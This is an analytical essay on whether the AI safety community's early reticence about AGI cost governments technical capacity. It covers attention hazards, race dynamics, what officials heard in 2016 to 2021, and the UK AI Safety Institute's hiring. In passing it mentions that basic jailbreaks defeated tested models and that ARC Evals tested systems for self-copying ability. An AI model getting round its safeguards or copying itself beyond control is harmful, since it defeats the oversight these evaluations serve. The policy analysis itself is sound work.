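# Costs and benefits of the AI safety community's early silence towards governments

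## Who kept quiet about AGI, and what did they hope to gain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the 2000s, a loose network of researchers, forum writers, non-profits and funders, usually called the AI safety community, has worried that AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Its members wrote extensively about the danger, but mostly for one another and for computer scientists. Until about 2023, many of them chose not to urge governments to take AGI and its strategic importance seriously.

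That practice, the reticence for short, is now disputed. Critics say it left governments without technical capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access and legal powers to test and understand frontier AI for themselves. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics say the reticence also left lawmakers without legal groundwork and officials without safety advisers they trusted. They add that it let AI companies and China hawks set the frame, the account of what an issue is about, which determines what counts as a problem and as a solution. China hawks are officials and commentators who treat AI mainly as a contest that the United States must win against China.

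The defence of silence rests on one large claimed benefit, that it may have delayed a race between states to build AGI. A government that understood what AGI could do might fund it or speed it up for fear that a rival would get there first. Weighing the costs of silence against this benefit requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the community had spoken to governments earlier.

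### A small community and a worry about attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that a more intelligent system would not necessarily be more moral, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people actually want (MIRI, 2024). The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on the same dangers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others argued on the web forum LessWrong or came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 survey of the field for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found only a few organisations devoted to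 reducing the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had real experience of mainstream AI research.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the vocabulary for discussing the dangers of speaking openly. It defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which drawing notice to an idea causes harm even if the idea is already public. An adversary cannot explore every way of doing damage, so pointing out the most potent ones makes his search easier. A country that talks constantly about defending itself against viral attack, for example, may be signalling to its enemies that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. The same reasoning applies to AGI. A defence ministry could fund any number of technologies, and a delegation of alarmed experts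 might lead it to choose AGI in a way that films about thinking machines do not.

Bostrom also gave reasons to distrust silence. He wrote that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because a secret is alluring; when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher*, it became a bestseller. He catalogued hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious any of them were.

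### What people said about keeping quiet

Keeping quiet about AGI was a habit with exceptions. It did not come from a ban or a single decision, so the evidence for it is mostly people's accounts of what they and their friends did.

In an early case, from about December 2013, the essayist Brian Tomasik posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong. He expected governments to take over AGI research eventually, feared that hostility between them would make them careless, and suggested donating to international cooperation. But a friend had pointed out that governments who heard too much about AI arms races might start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety work. Before posting, Tomasik therefore held two private conversations about whether to do so, and the consensus was that sharing the idea on LessWrong would do more good than harm.

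One commenter was incredulous that the poster had published the idea when the main open question was whether to discuss it in public. The reply was that a forum post was hardly a campaign in government circles. Another commenter thought governments might overlook AGI until it was too late for them to build it first, and said of this oversight that "we should probably encourage it."

The participants distinguished between discussing AGI among themselves and raising it with officials. Tomasik did not think it obvious that telling governments would be bad, since they might rein in a free-for-all among private developers, but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone tried. The longer version of his essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), justifies this with the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take a step on their own judgement,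 whoever most overrates the step takes it for everybody. Waiting for agreement is the remedy, but if nobody convenes the discussion, everyone stays silent without having decided to.

Tomasik wrote one of the best early documents of the reticence, but he leaned towards talking. His "gut feeling" was that the risk was small. He reasoned that the basic idea was already in popular films, and that governments cannot design verification or restrictions for a technology they do not know about. Officials who started thinking decades ahead would also have time to negotiate before they lost much ground, and so less cause to panic. He also noted that analysts of military arms races seldom worry about discussing them in public, though he granted that those who do worry might keep quiet.

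Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the plainest admission in a 2023 forum discussion. While citing official documents and speeches to dispute the claim that world leaders had never heard of the debate, he agreed that many effective altruists and rationalists (the circle around LessWrong), including MIRI, had made a "conscious effort" over the years to keep AGI from becoming a leading political issue. The statement is credible because he was conceding a point about his own side to a critic. He did not say how many people took part, or how often anyone passed up a real chance to talk to an official.

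Another writer, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum in the same year, had been "slightly against" talking to governments about AGI before ChatGPT. The writer feared that government interest would bring in money and shorten the time left before AGI. After ChatGPT, with companies already racing, the writer changed their mind completely and came to see preparing governments for an emergency stop as one of the best options available.

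When Akash Wasil sought advice on how policymakers might receive his ideas, he asked people who worked on AI governance. Even among them, the vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer about anything, he recounts in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Many told him that such engagement was important and very neglected. He then held some 50 to 70 meetings himself in May and June of 2023. His sample was whoever he happened to ask, and it doesn't show how many had dealt with the executive branch.

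### The taboo on slowing AI

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) described a related reticence, about slowing AI rather than about talking to governments. She wrote that people worried about extinction had dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down for years, and she agreed with another forum writer that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on it. She added that she was only one person looking at a large community and that things might be different in Washington. Someone could respect that taboo and still brief a minister, or break it by lobbying only the AI companies. But anyone who thought slowing AI was not an option had much less to ask of a government.

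Grace collected the reasons people gave her. Three came from the blogger Scott Alexander:

- A slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so that others would win an arms race.
- Coordinating the whole world looks wildly difficult.
- Agitating for it would betray the AI researchers who are friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needs.

She had heard seven more in conversation:

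- Delay is futile, because everyone would just die a few years later.
- Convincing even AI professors of the danger is close to impossible, let alone the public.
- Nobody can want humanity to go without powerful AI for ever.
- Faster progress may be safer, for instance because it comes more smoothly, or because safety work goes best just before the dangerous systems arrive.
- Particular ways of slowing down have their own costs, such as losing the influence of safety-minded staff inside AI companies.
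- Advanced AI would reduce other risks to human survival by more than it adds.
- Regulators do not understand advanced AI and would regulate it badly.

She also suspected less respectable motives. Some people hoped to live to see the benefits. Others disliked looking like Luddites, found the science too absorbing to oppose, or shied away from a project that would put them in conflict with anybody.

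Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and pointed out that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. None of the ten reasons is that governments would start racing if someone told them about AGI. Her list does include an arms race, but it is one that already exists and that the careful side would lose. By the end of 2022, at least in Grace's part of the community, the attention hazard was not the explanation people gave for their inaction.

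### Four motives, one of them meant to buy time

One motive for keeping quiet was fear of starting a race between states. The defence of the reticence relies on this motive, which had respectable theory behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has an incentive to finish first, and the worry is that it will skimp on safety to do so. There was also a little evidence about how soldiers reason. Tomasik quotes a conversation in which the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This was a seminar discussion, not government policy, but it was exactly the reaction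 that the people who kept quiet feared.

Whether talking to governments about AGI would set off a race depends on what officials take away from it, as a toy game in Grace's essay illustrates. Two players each decide whether to build AI, and a player who builds gives up one unit. If the AI turns out safe, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. If it turns out unsafe, both players lose ten. When the chance of ruin is 50 per cent, each player does best to copy the other. Building alone loses a player one unit on average, compared with nothing if neither builds. Holding back while the rival builds loses ten, compared with an average of six for building too. Below a 45 per cent chance of ruin, a player does best to build whatever the rival does, and above 90 per cent, a player does best never to build. Grace invented the numbers and stresses that they are only illustrative. But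 officials who learned that AGI is powerful, and not that it might kill them too, would be in the range where building is the better choice whatever the rival does.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this argument soon after ChatGPT appeared, trying to dissuade an author from publishing a popular book on uncontrollable AI. The commenter reasoned that misuse is easier to understand than accident, so almost any country would probably conclude that China was developing bad AGI and that it had to develop a good one first. The commenter added that France alone could put $50 billion into the field, when the largest training runs probably cost less than $200 million. The author replied that it had probably been too late to keep the subject quiet since Arthur C. Clarke wrote *2001*, and that the book would come out anyway.

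**Doubt that officials would act well.** In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how policymakers had handled events that resembled the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six similarities, including unpredictable timing, little prior experience, a hard problem of global coordination and strong personal incentives for policymakers to solve the problem. Climate change did not fit because its harms fall mostly on poor people far from power. Geomagnetic storms were too small a threat, and the eradication of smallpox fit only partly.

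The 2008 financial crisis came closest. Senior people had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive leverage, and nobody dealt with some of the dangers because they fell outside every agency's remit. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would cope with AGI. He also looked at the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast, but he read only the first hundred pages of one book.

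MIRI said it could not draw confident conclusions from any of this. The study also addressed how much effort to put into AGI risk compared with other causes, and contained no advice on whether to brief governments. Anyone who stayed silent because they thought officials were hopeless had little research to support that view.

Open Philanthropy feared that publicity would lead governments to hold AI back too early, which is close to the opposite of fearing that they would speed it up. In 2016, Karnofsky expected government regulation of AI at that time to be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to think about misuse would give them a reason to seek attention and so bring on such regulation. He mentions that institutions might "race" to deploy powerful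 AI and take too little care, but not as a reason for keeping quiet. He did not propose silence as the remedy, and was interested in funding credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts ended up arguing against it.

A year later, his colleague Daniel Dewey did warn of a race. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an effective altruism audience that as influential actors noticed what AI might do, there could be pre-emptive conflict and arms races between governments or companies. He admitted that the community had emphasized such strategic risks less than technical ones. He proposed training experts in advance, so that nobody would have to make up a strategy in a last-minute panic, but conceded that his team was not really sure how to build a field of AI strategy. He also said that Open Philanthropy was already "interacting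 a lot with government groups", along with think tanks and companies. His account fits a funder that talked to officials quietly and had not worked out what to tell them, and is hard to reconcile with one that enforced silence.

Some people kept quiet because they feared looking eccentric. Bostrom called this a signalling hazard: some topics attract cranks, so able scholars avoid them to protect their reputations, and important work goes undone. The safety community usually worried about how it looked to AI researchers, and only rarely to politicians. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Karnofsky feared the same hostility. Bensinger suggested that caution about alienating machine-learning researchers might explain some of the guarded public language that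 others attributed to politics. People with this motive keep quiet to protect a working relationship, and any delay to a race between states is incidental.

**Preference for technical work.** Much of the silence may have been a side effect of focusing on technical work rather than a deliberate strategy. MIRI says it spent most of its time on alignment research and on outreach to people who might do such research. It had long put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, which seemed obviously difficult. Dewey likewise told his audience that the community had no very good ways to change the speed of AI development. People who believe that will assign their few staff to mathematics and doctoral fellowships, and officials will not hear from them.

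How the silence ended helps to tell these motives apart. The forum writer who had been slightly against speaking changed sides because the race had begun, as one would expect of someone worried about the attention hazard. MIRI gives different reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and in 2023 it found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority, and MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI attributes its change to new evidence about technical research and officials' receptiveness. So even if the silence delayed a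 race, that delay can count as the intended benefit of only part of it.

### Three questions for every alleged cost

Each criticism of the silence is that governments lacked something because the people who knew about AGI kept quiet. Whether a criticism holds therefore depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Was the thing missing?
2. Would earlier speech have supplied it?
3. Did its absence change anything that mattered?

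Budgets, job advertisements and published evaluations can show whether a government had staff who could test a frontier model in a given year. It is much harder to say whether a visit from worried researchers in 2016 would have led it to hire them. That depends on who would have gone, what they would have asked for, and whether any official would have spent money on a technology that many experts then thought was decades away. MIRI was pleasantly surprised by officials' willingness to listen in 2023, but this doesn't help much, because they may have been willing all along or ChatGPT may have made them willing. The harm from lacking testers also depends on timing. A state may lose nothing for years if no model needs testing, or it may lack testers in the one month when a decision depends on their judgement. Documents can usually show what a government lacked, but any claim about what speaking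 earlier would have achieved is always partly a guess, and criticism of the silence is only as strong as that guess.

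## How much had governments already heard about AGI before ChatGPT?

Officials may do nothing about AGI because they have never heard of it, because they have heard of it but don't believe it, or because nobody keeps asking them for something specific. Complaints about the AI safety community's silence usually assume the first reason. Speaking earlier would have fixed some of these problems more easily than others, so it matters which of them governments had before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

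### The White House looks at superintelligence

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It then invited written comments and received 161. The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out in October. The subcommittee that wrote it included representatives of the Department of Defense, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council.

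The council's account of the danger could have appeared on LessWrong. It described how a sufficiently intelligent AI might design better AIs, which would design better ones still, until machines were far ahead of people. If computers controlled many critical systems by then, humans could at best lose control of their destiny and at worst go extinct. But the council concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy."

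One reason was that the council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

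The council's view that human-level AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years is hard to reconcile with a survey it cited, in which half of the AI researchers thought such AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, only 24 years away. The argument about identical policies depends less on timing, but it is also incomplete. A government that expected AGI in the 2030s would presumably want its own computing power and people able to test the systems, and ordinary work on privacy or self-driving cars does not provide those.

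The council recommended that its subcommittee track milestones in AI and report regularly to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that industry say when milestones were likely to be reached soon. Researchers had told officials to look for a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, and for a program that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly pick up Chinese to French, or write poetry in Russian. By the time of ChatGPT, a single language model could do all of these. Officials had a fairly accurate description of the warning signs six years in advance, but the Obama administration left office three months after publishing it, and its successors had little reason to keep checking for them unless somebody asked them to.

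### What the worried people asked for

The safety community discussed AGI openly in public comments to the White House in 2016. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from these comments, including letters from MIRI itself, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks), the University of Cambridge and OpenAI.

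Their requests were modest. Bostrom proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, such as how to supervise a system when feedback is scarce and how to interrupt one that has an incentive to resist. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on getting AI to understand its users' values. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted more money for several safety research agendas. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI scientists to make a habit of looking for ways their own systems might fail, as is common in computer security.

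MIRI's Nate Soares came closest to addressing the strategic problem. He recommended that policymakers encourage AI developers to cooperate, perhaps through multinational projects, to discourage races. He also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space." MIRI warned that the full letters it excerpted contained important nuance, but it chose to quote this part of its own main recommendation.

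Officials also heard from sceptics. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told them that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and that it might never happen. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of what AI is. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs."

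Given those letters, it is not surprising that the council recommended research on long-term problems and no sweeping rules, which is roughly what MIRI had asked for. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations about AGI "reasonable." It is hard to fault the White House for ignoring a warning in 2016 when MIRI, one of the most worried organisations in the field, was pleased with the response.

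Bill Hibbard, whose 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* had called for democratic control over the development of AI, was less pleased. His *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* argued that this underestimate had led to weak recommendations about transparency. He was asking for something a government could do, and the request did not come from the organisations that had the most to say about AGI.

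### A president, the Pentagon and fifty states

Barack Obama also discussed AGI in a 2016 interview with WIRED, from which the Future of Humanity Institute published two exchanges. He said he had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile states or groups using AI to break into systems, which he considered an extension of ordinary cybersecurity. When Joi Ito of MIT said that a few people gave AGI a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years, Obama joked that somebody should stand close to the power cord.

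Obama said he had talked to Elon Musk about superintelligence. In the passage quoted by Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future of the World*, he attributed his impression of how far off general AI was to his top science advisers. He thought it prudent to have benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. If it took three decades or five, he said, a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do.

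The Pentagon received similar advice in January 2017 from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, in a study sponsored by the Defense Department's research and engineering office. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017) recommended that the department's work on AGI "should be modest," because AGI was not a rapidly advancing area. Its best-known line was harsher, calling claims of an existential threat at best "uninformed," according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON attributed that opinion to most computer scientists, so the Pentagon was hearing the profession's view as well as the group's own.

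Although JASON dismissed AGI, it took some dangers of AI seriously. As Steven Aftergood explained for the Federation of American Scientists, the group warned that neural networks failed in ways people had very little intuition for, and that engineers might have no good way to validate them for use in weapons. It also advised the Pentagon to employ a "knowledgeable cadre" to follow the fastest-moving areas of AI.

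A Harvard study of AI and national security was less dismissive later that year. It dealt mostly with weapons and espionage, but called it "speculative but plausible" that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence (Washington Times, 2017). Anyone in Washington who followed the subject could therefore find experts on both sides, though far more agreed with JASON.

Elon Musk made the most prominent attempt to warn governments about AI on 15 July 2017, when he spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*, reported that he called for swift and decisive government intervention. According to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), Nevada governor Brian Sandoval raised the subject by asking with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered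 that robots would do everything better than people, but that jobs were not his main worry. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted him as saying that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to be "proactive," because by the time governments reacted it would be too late.

Musk also talked to the governors about solar energy, space travel and self-driving cars. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) notes that before warning about AI, he asked some governors to lift the franchise laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. He was asking them to regulate a technology that most of them had no agency to oversee, while also seeking less regulation of his own products. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg criticized the speech, and that by August Musk was making his warnings somewhat more pragmatic. Congress did not pass a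 law on AGI in response.

Even politicians who worried about AI did not necessarily act on it. In her 2017 memoir, Hillary Clinton wrote that every campaign trip to Silicon Valley had left her more alarmed about AI. She said her staff lived in fear that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and added that perhaps she should have. No group of voters or organised lobby would have rewarded a candidate for raising the issue.

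### Britain and the United Nations in 2021

The British government went further than the Americans had. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence." The idea had reached Downing Street by then. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until late 2020, had followed LessWrong's arguments about AGI for years, and in a 2021 speech Johnson quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk.

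That sentence shows that at least one government knew of AGI. It is weaker evidence that ministers believed in the danger, because officials can add a sentence to a long strategy without spending anything on it. Britain didn't set up a government team to evaluate frontier models until 2023, after ChatGPT. Still, someone inside the state had got the concern into official policy, and a campaigner could have quoted it to ministers when asking for money.

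Also in 2021, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for international cooperation. It mentions existential risk and long-termism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future matter greatly. It also proposes regulating AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values." The plan thus presented these terms to UN member states, but its proposal on AI could cover anything from privacy to extinction. The secretary-general also has no power to require states to test or restrict models.

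Parts of the US government had clearly heard of AGI by 2016, and so had the British government and the UN by 2021. American officials mostly thought AGI was too distant to matter, while the British government said it was concerned but had not yet built much in response. There is little sign that anyone kept pressing governments for a particular measure. In 2016 the safety groups asked chiefly for research, and MIRI advised against broad regulation. Musk did demand regulation at a governors' meeting, but this was not a sustained campaign.

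### Would officials have listened?

Perhaps more pressure would have changed nothing, because officials had listened and were right, by the standards of the time, to remain unpersuaded. A commenter on Grace's essay about slowing AI argued this in 2022. If most scientists and policymakers had thought the risk was high, the commenter said, governments could have put tens of billions of dollars into safety research, and Musk could have got further when he took his case to them. But in the commenter's view, policymakers and AI experts generally thought the danger was too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress.

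Others in that discussion thought the public was a more promising audience. One said that ordinary people were already afraid of AI, and that public opposition had slowed genetically modified crops even though it was weaker than concern about climate change. The first commenter replied that leaders would not act on fears that their advisers, academics and the press considered confused. According to this commenter, Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decided that it needed no attention because the threat was not immediate.

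The documents support much of this. The White House relied on expert consensus, JASON cited the view of most computer scientists, and the main professional associations had written in to say the fears were misplaced. An official who received MIRI's letter in 2016 and wanted a second opinion would have got a discouraging one. Officials were unlikely to overrule the profession on the word of a few small non-profits, so the community's preference for winning over AI researchers first also looks sensible, apart from any fear of starting a race between states.

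The objection also fits what people in the community believed shortly before ChatGPT. In December 2021, Gooen (2021) pointed out in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* that several firms openly said they were building AGI, yet governments treated them like any other exciting AI company. He expected somebody would notice if a firm announced a private nuclear arsenal. He did not think ignorance could still explain the difference, because *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014 and both Musk and Bill Gates had talked publicly about the danger.

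The replies offered several explanations:

- A commenter called aogara, who worked in data science, had never met anyone outside effective altruism who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades.
- Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought governments about as interested in near-term AI as in clean technology or satellites. He expected them to pay more attention as transformative AI came closer, as they had with nuclear weapons and cyberweapons.
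- David Manheim said that agencies could not simply act on whatever worried them. The Defense Department could not publicly interfere with domestic business, and the FBI could only enforce laws that already existed.
- Another commenter, Mjreard, took Obama's interview to show that sensible officials understood the case but had elections to win. To them, superintelligence was dinner-party conversation.

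These explanations are plausible, and Belfield's forecast looks good given the attention that followed ChatGPT. But they all concern what governments and experts were like. The discussion would have benefited from a count of how many participants had ever met an official and asked for something. Wasil's enquiries two years later suggest that few had.

Peter Wildeford asked Gooen what it would look like if the US government were concerned about AGI. Gooen's suggestions included politicians talking publicly about AGI, agencies publishing detailed scenarios, intelligence officers attending AGI conferences, and the government hiring people who understood the subject. Some of this had happened. Obama had talked about it, the White House had published a short account of the danger, and people with ties to the safety community, such as Jason Matheny, had held senior posts. There were also official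 inquiries into AI strategy, notably the National Security Commission on AI. But this scattered activity did not amount to a department with a budget and a duty to act on AGI. Manheim's warning that outsiders cannot see what agencies do privately also applies to any judgement based on published documents.

A consultation letter, a few magazine questions and one session with governors show how officials reacted to hearing about AGI in passing. They don't show how officials would have responded if the same five people had visited the same committee every month for five years, brought it each new result, and helped its staff write a budget line. Such campaigns often fail, and this one would have faced a sceptical profession. But nobody tried one before ChatGPT, so this record can't prove that officials would never have listened.

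The prediction is more convincing for some requests than for others. A proposal in 2017 to license or halt the training of large AI models would almost certainly have failed, because officials would have had to believe that AGI was both near and dangerous when their own advisers said it was neither. A proposal to hire a dozen engineers to follow progress in AI would have required them to accept much less. The National Science and Technology Council had already recommended monitoring milestones, and JASON had recommended a knowledgeable cadre, although neither accepted that superintelligence was an urgent threat. An advocate could have asked the government to carry out its own advisers' recommendations without mentioning extinction.

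## Did the silence leave states without people who understood frontier AI?

In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, gave these figures in the first progress report (2023) of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government team meant to test frontier models, soon after he took charge of it.

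Hogarth was reporting on his own success, so he had some reason to make the starting point look bad. He also counted only one department, and intelligence agencies don't publish how many machine-learning specialists they have. But other rich democracies seem to have been no better off. In October 2023 Hogarth claimed to be building the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, and the American and European equivalents didn't start work until the following year.

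### From one researcher to thirty in a year

Computer Weekly reported that the British government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. By early September, Hogarth's researchers had over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years. He chose this measure himself, and it is flattering because adding up careers makes a few senior people look like a large team. Yarin Gal, the research director, also kept his professorship at Oxford.

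The Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). They had begun testing models before their release. By May there were more than 30 researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and they had published their first results, from tests of publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and resistance to misuse. The models could supply knowledge useful for harm in some areas but struggled in others. Even basic "jailbreaks," prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them.

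So a government with one specialist had a working test team in under a year. Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report (2023) that the hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join, because the companies offered far more money as well as prestige and the chance to learn. He said the Taskforce could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission." The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also backed the team and released a senior member of his private office to run it. In June 2023, several large AI companies promised it early access to their models.

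The researchers came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. One of the Taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. This makes the silence harder to criticise. The community's preference for technical research kept people away from ministers during the quiet years, but many of the people a minister could later hire learned their skills by doing that research. A government that went looking in 2016 would have found far fewer of them, since Karnofsky could find only a few organisations in the field that year.

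### Why other governments hired more slowly

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency with about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion. In early 2024 VentureBeat reported that senators had asked for $10 million for the new institute and that the source of its funding was unclear. The institute got the $10 million, but NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 per cent in the same year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted more money for the agency. On a budget of $1.6 billion, that is a cut of about $160 million, or sixteen times what the institute got. NIST's director told a House hearing that she had had to freeze hiring, according to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*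 (2024).

More than a year after ChatGPT's release, members of Congress had heard plenty about AI, and they still cut the budget of the agency that was supposed to test it. They gave the institute another $10 million in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute now gets £66 million a year, or roughly $89 million, so the American institute's appropriations over three years total about a third of what the British one gets in a single year.

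The European Union had a different problem. Its AI Office was to open in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had "more than 100 experts," in the words of data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* (2025), though the two figures may not count the same people. By September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and still had no head for its safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists the obstacles:

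- Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures.
- Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited.
- Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was political pressure to balance the nationalities.
- Few AI specialists with European citizenship wanted to live in Brussels.

The EU had started work on its AI law well before ChatGPT, but in this case early attention did not lead to early hiring. Britain had no such law and hired faster. It paid more than usual civil service rates, opened many technical roles to people of nearly all nationalities, and let its AI institute skip much of the ordinary bureaucracy.

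Low public pay makes hiring hard everywhere, so it can't explain why Britain did so much better than Brussels. Hiring rules explain more of that difference, and a small science budget explains more of the American shortfall. A critic of the silence can reply that all these problems result from indifference. Ministers who badly want specialists will find the money and waive the rules, as Sunak's government did, and earlier warnings might have made them want specialists earlier. That reply is fair for Britain but weaker for the United States, where the warnings were loud by 2024 and funding stayed at $10 million.

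Access to models was another obstacle, and it would have been greater for an earlier government team. Outsiders can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give access. The companies agreed in 2023, when a prime minister was asking and the issue had international attention, but a few civil servants asking in 2019 would have had much less leverage.

Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, probably during Donald Trump's second term. He also argued that AI was the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had basically not funded. Defence money had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space, the internet and microprocessors, which gave officials an understanding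 of those technologies that they lacked by default with AI.

Buchanan was defending his own record, but his account weakens both sides of the argument. He took AGI seriously and worked in the White House, yet the testing body he left behind was still tiny, so convincing even a well-placed official was not enough. On the other hand, if states usually come to understand a technology by funding it, the surest way to give them expertise in AGI was to get them to fund it, which many of the people who kept quiet were trying to prevent. A campaign for a small testing unit might have given states expertise without leading them to fund AGI, but a campaign to convince the Pentagon that AGI mattered might not have.

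### What an earlier start could have bought

If a state can build a decent team within a year of deciding to, not having built one earlier delays it by about a year. On this view, Britain lost little, because its testers were ready in early 2024, when the models they examined still struggled with many dangerous tasks. A team founded in 2018 would have spent its first few years studying systems that could barely hold a conversation.

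I don't think this settles it, because the British example is a generous one.

Hogarth was recruiting from a small international pool of researchers, and he got to it first. If ten governments had tried the same thing that summer, they would have been competing for the same people. The EU AI Office lost at least two of its staff to the British institute in 2025. Earlier public funding for doctoral students could have made the pool larger, but that would have taken most of a decade. That funding is also the one thing the safety groups did ask the White House for in 2016, so it is hard to blame its absence on their silence.

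The team was also small, with about two dozen people. David Krueger, an early recruit from Cambridge, went back to academia and advocacy after six months. Hogarth had announced in October 2023 that Rumman Chowdhury would join as a research director, but by the following February she had agreed to collaborate in some other way. Losing two prominent people mattered more for this team than it would have for an agency with ten years of trained staff.

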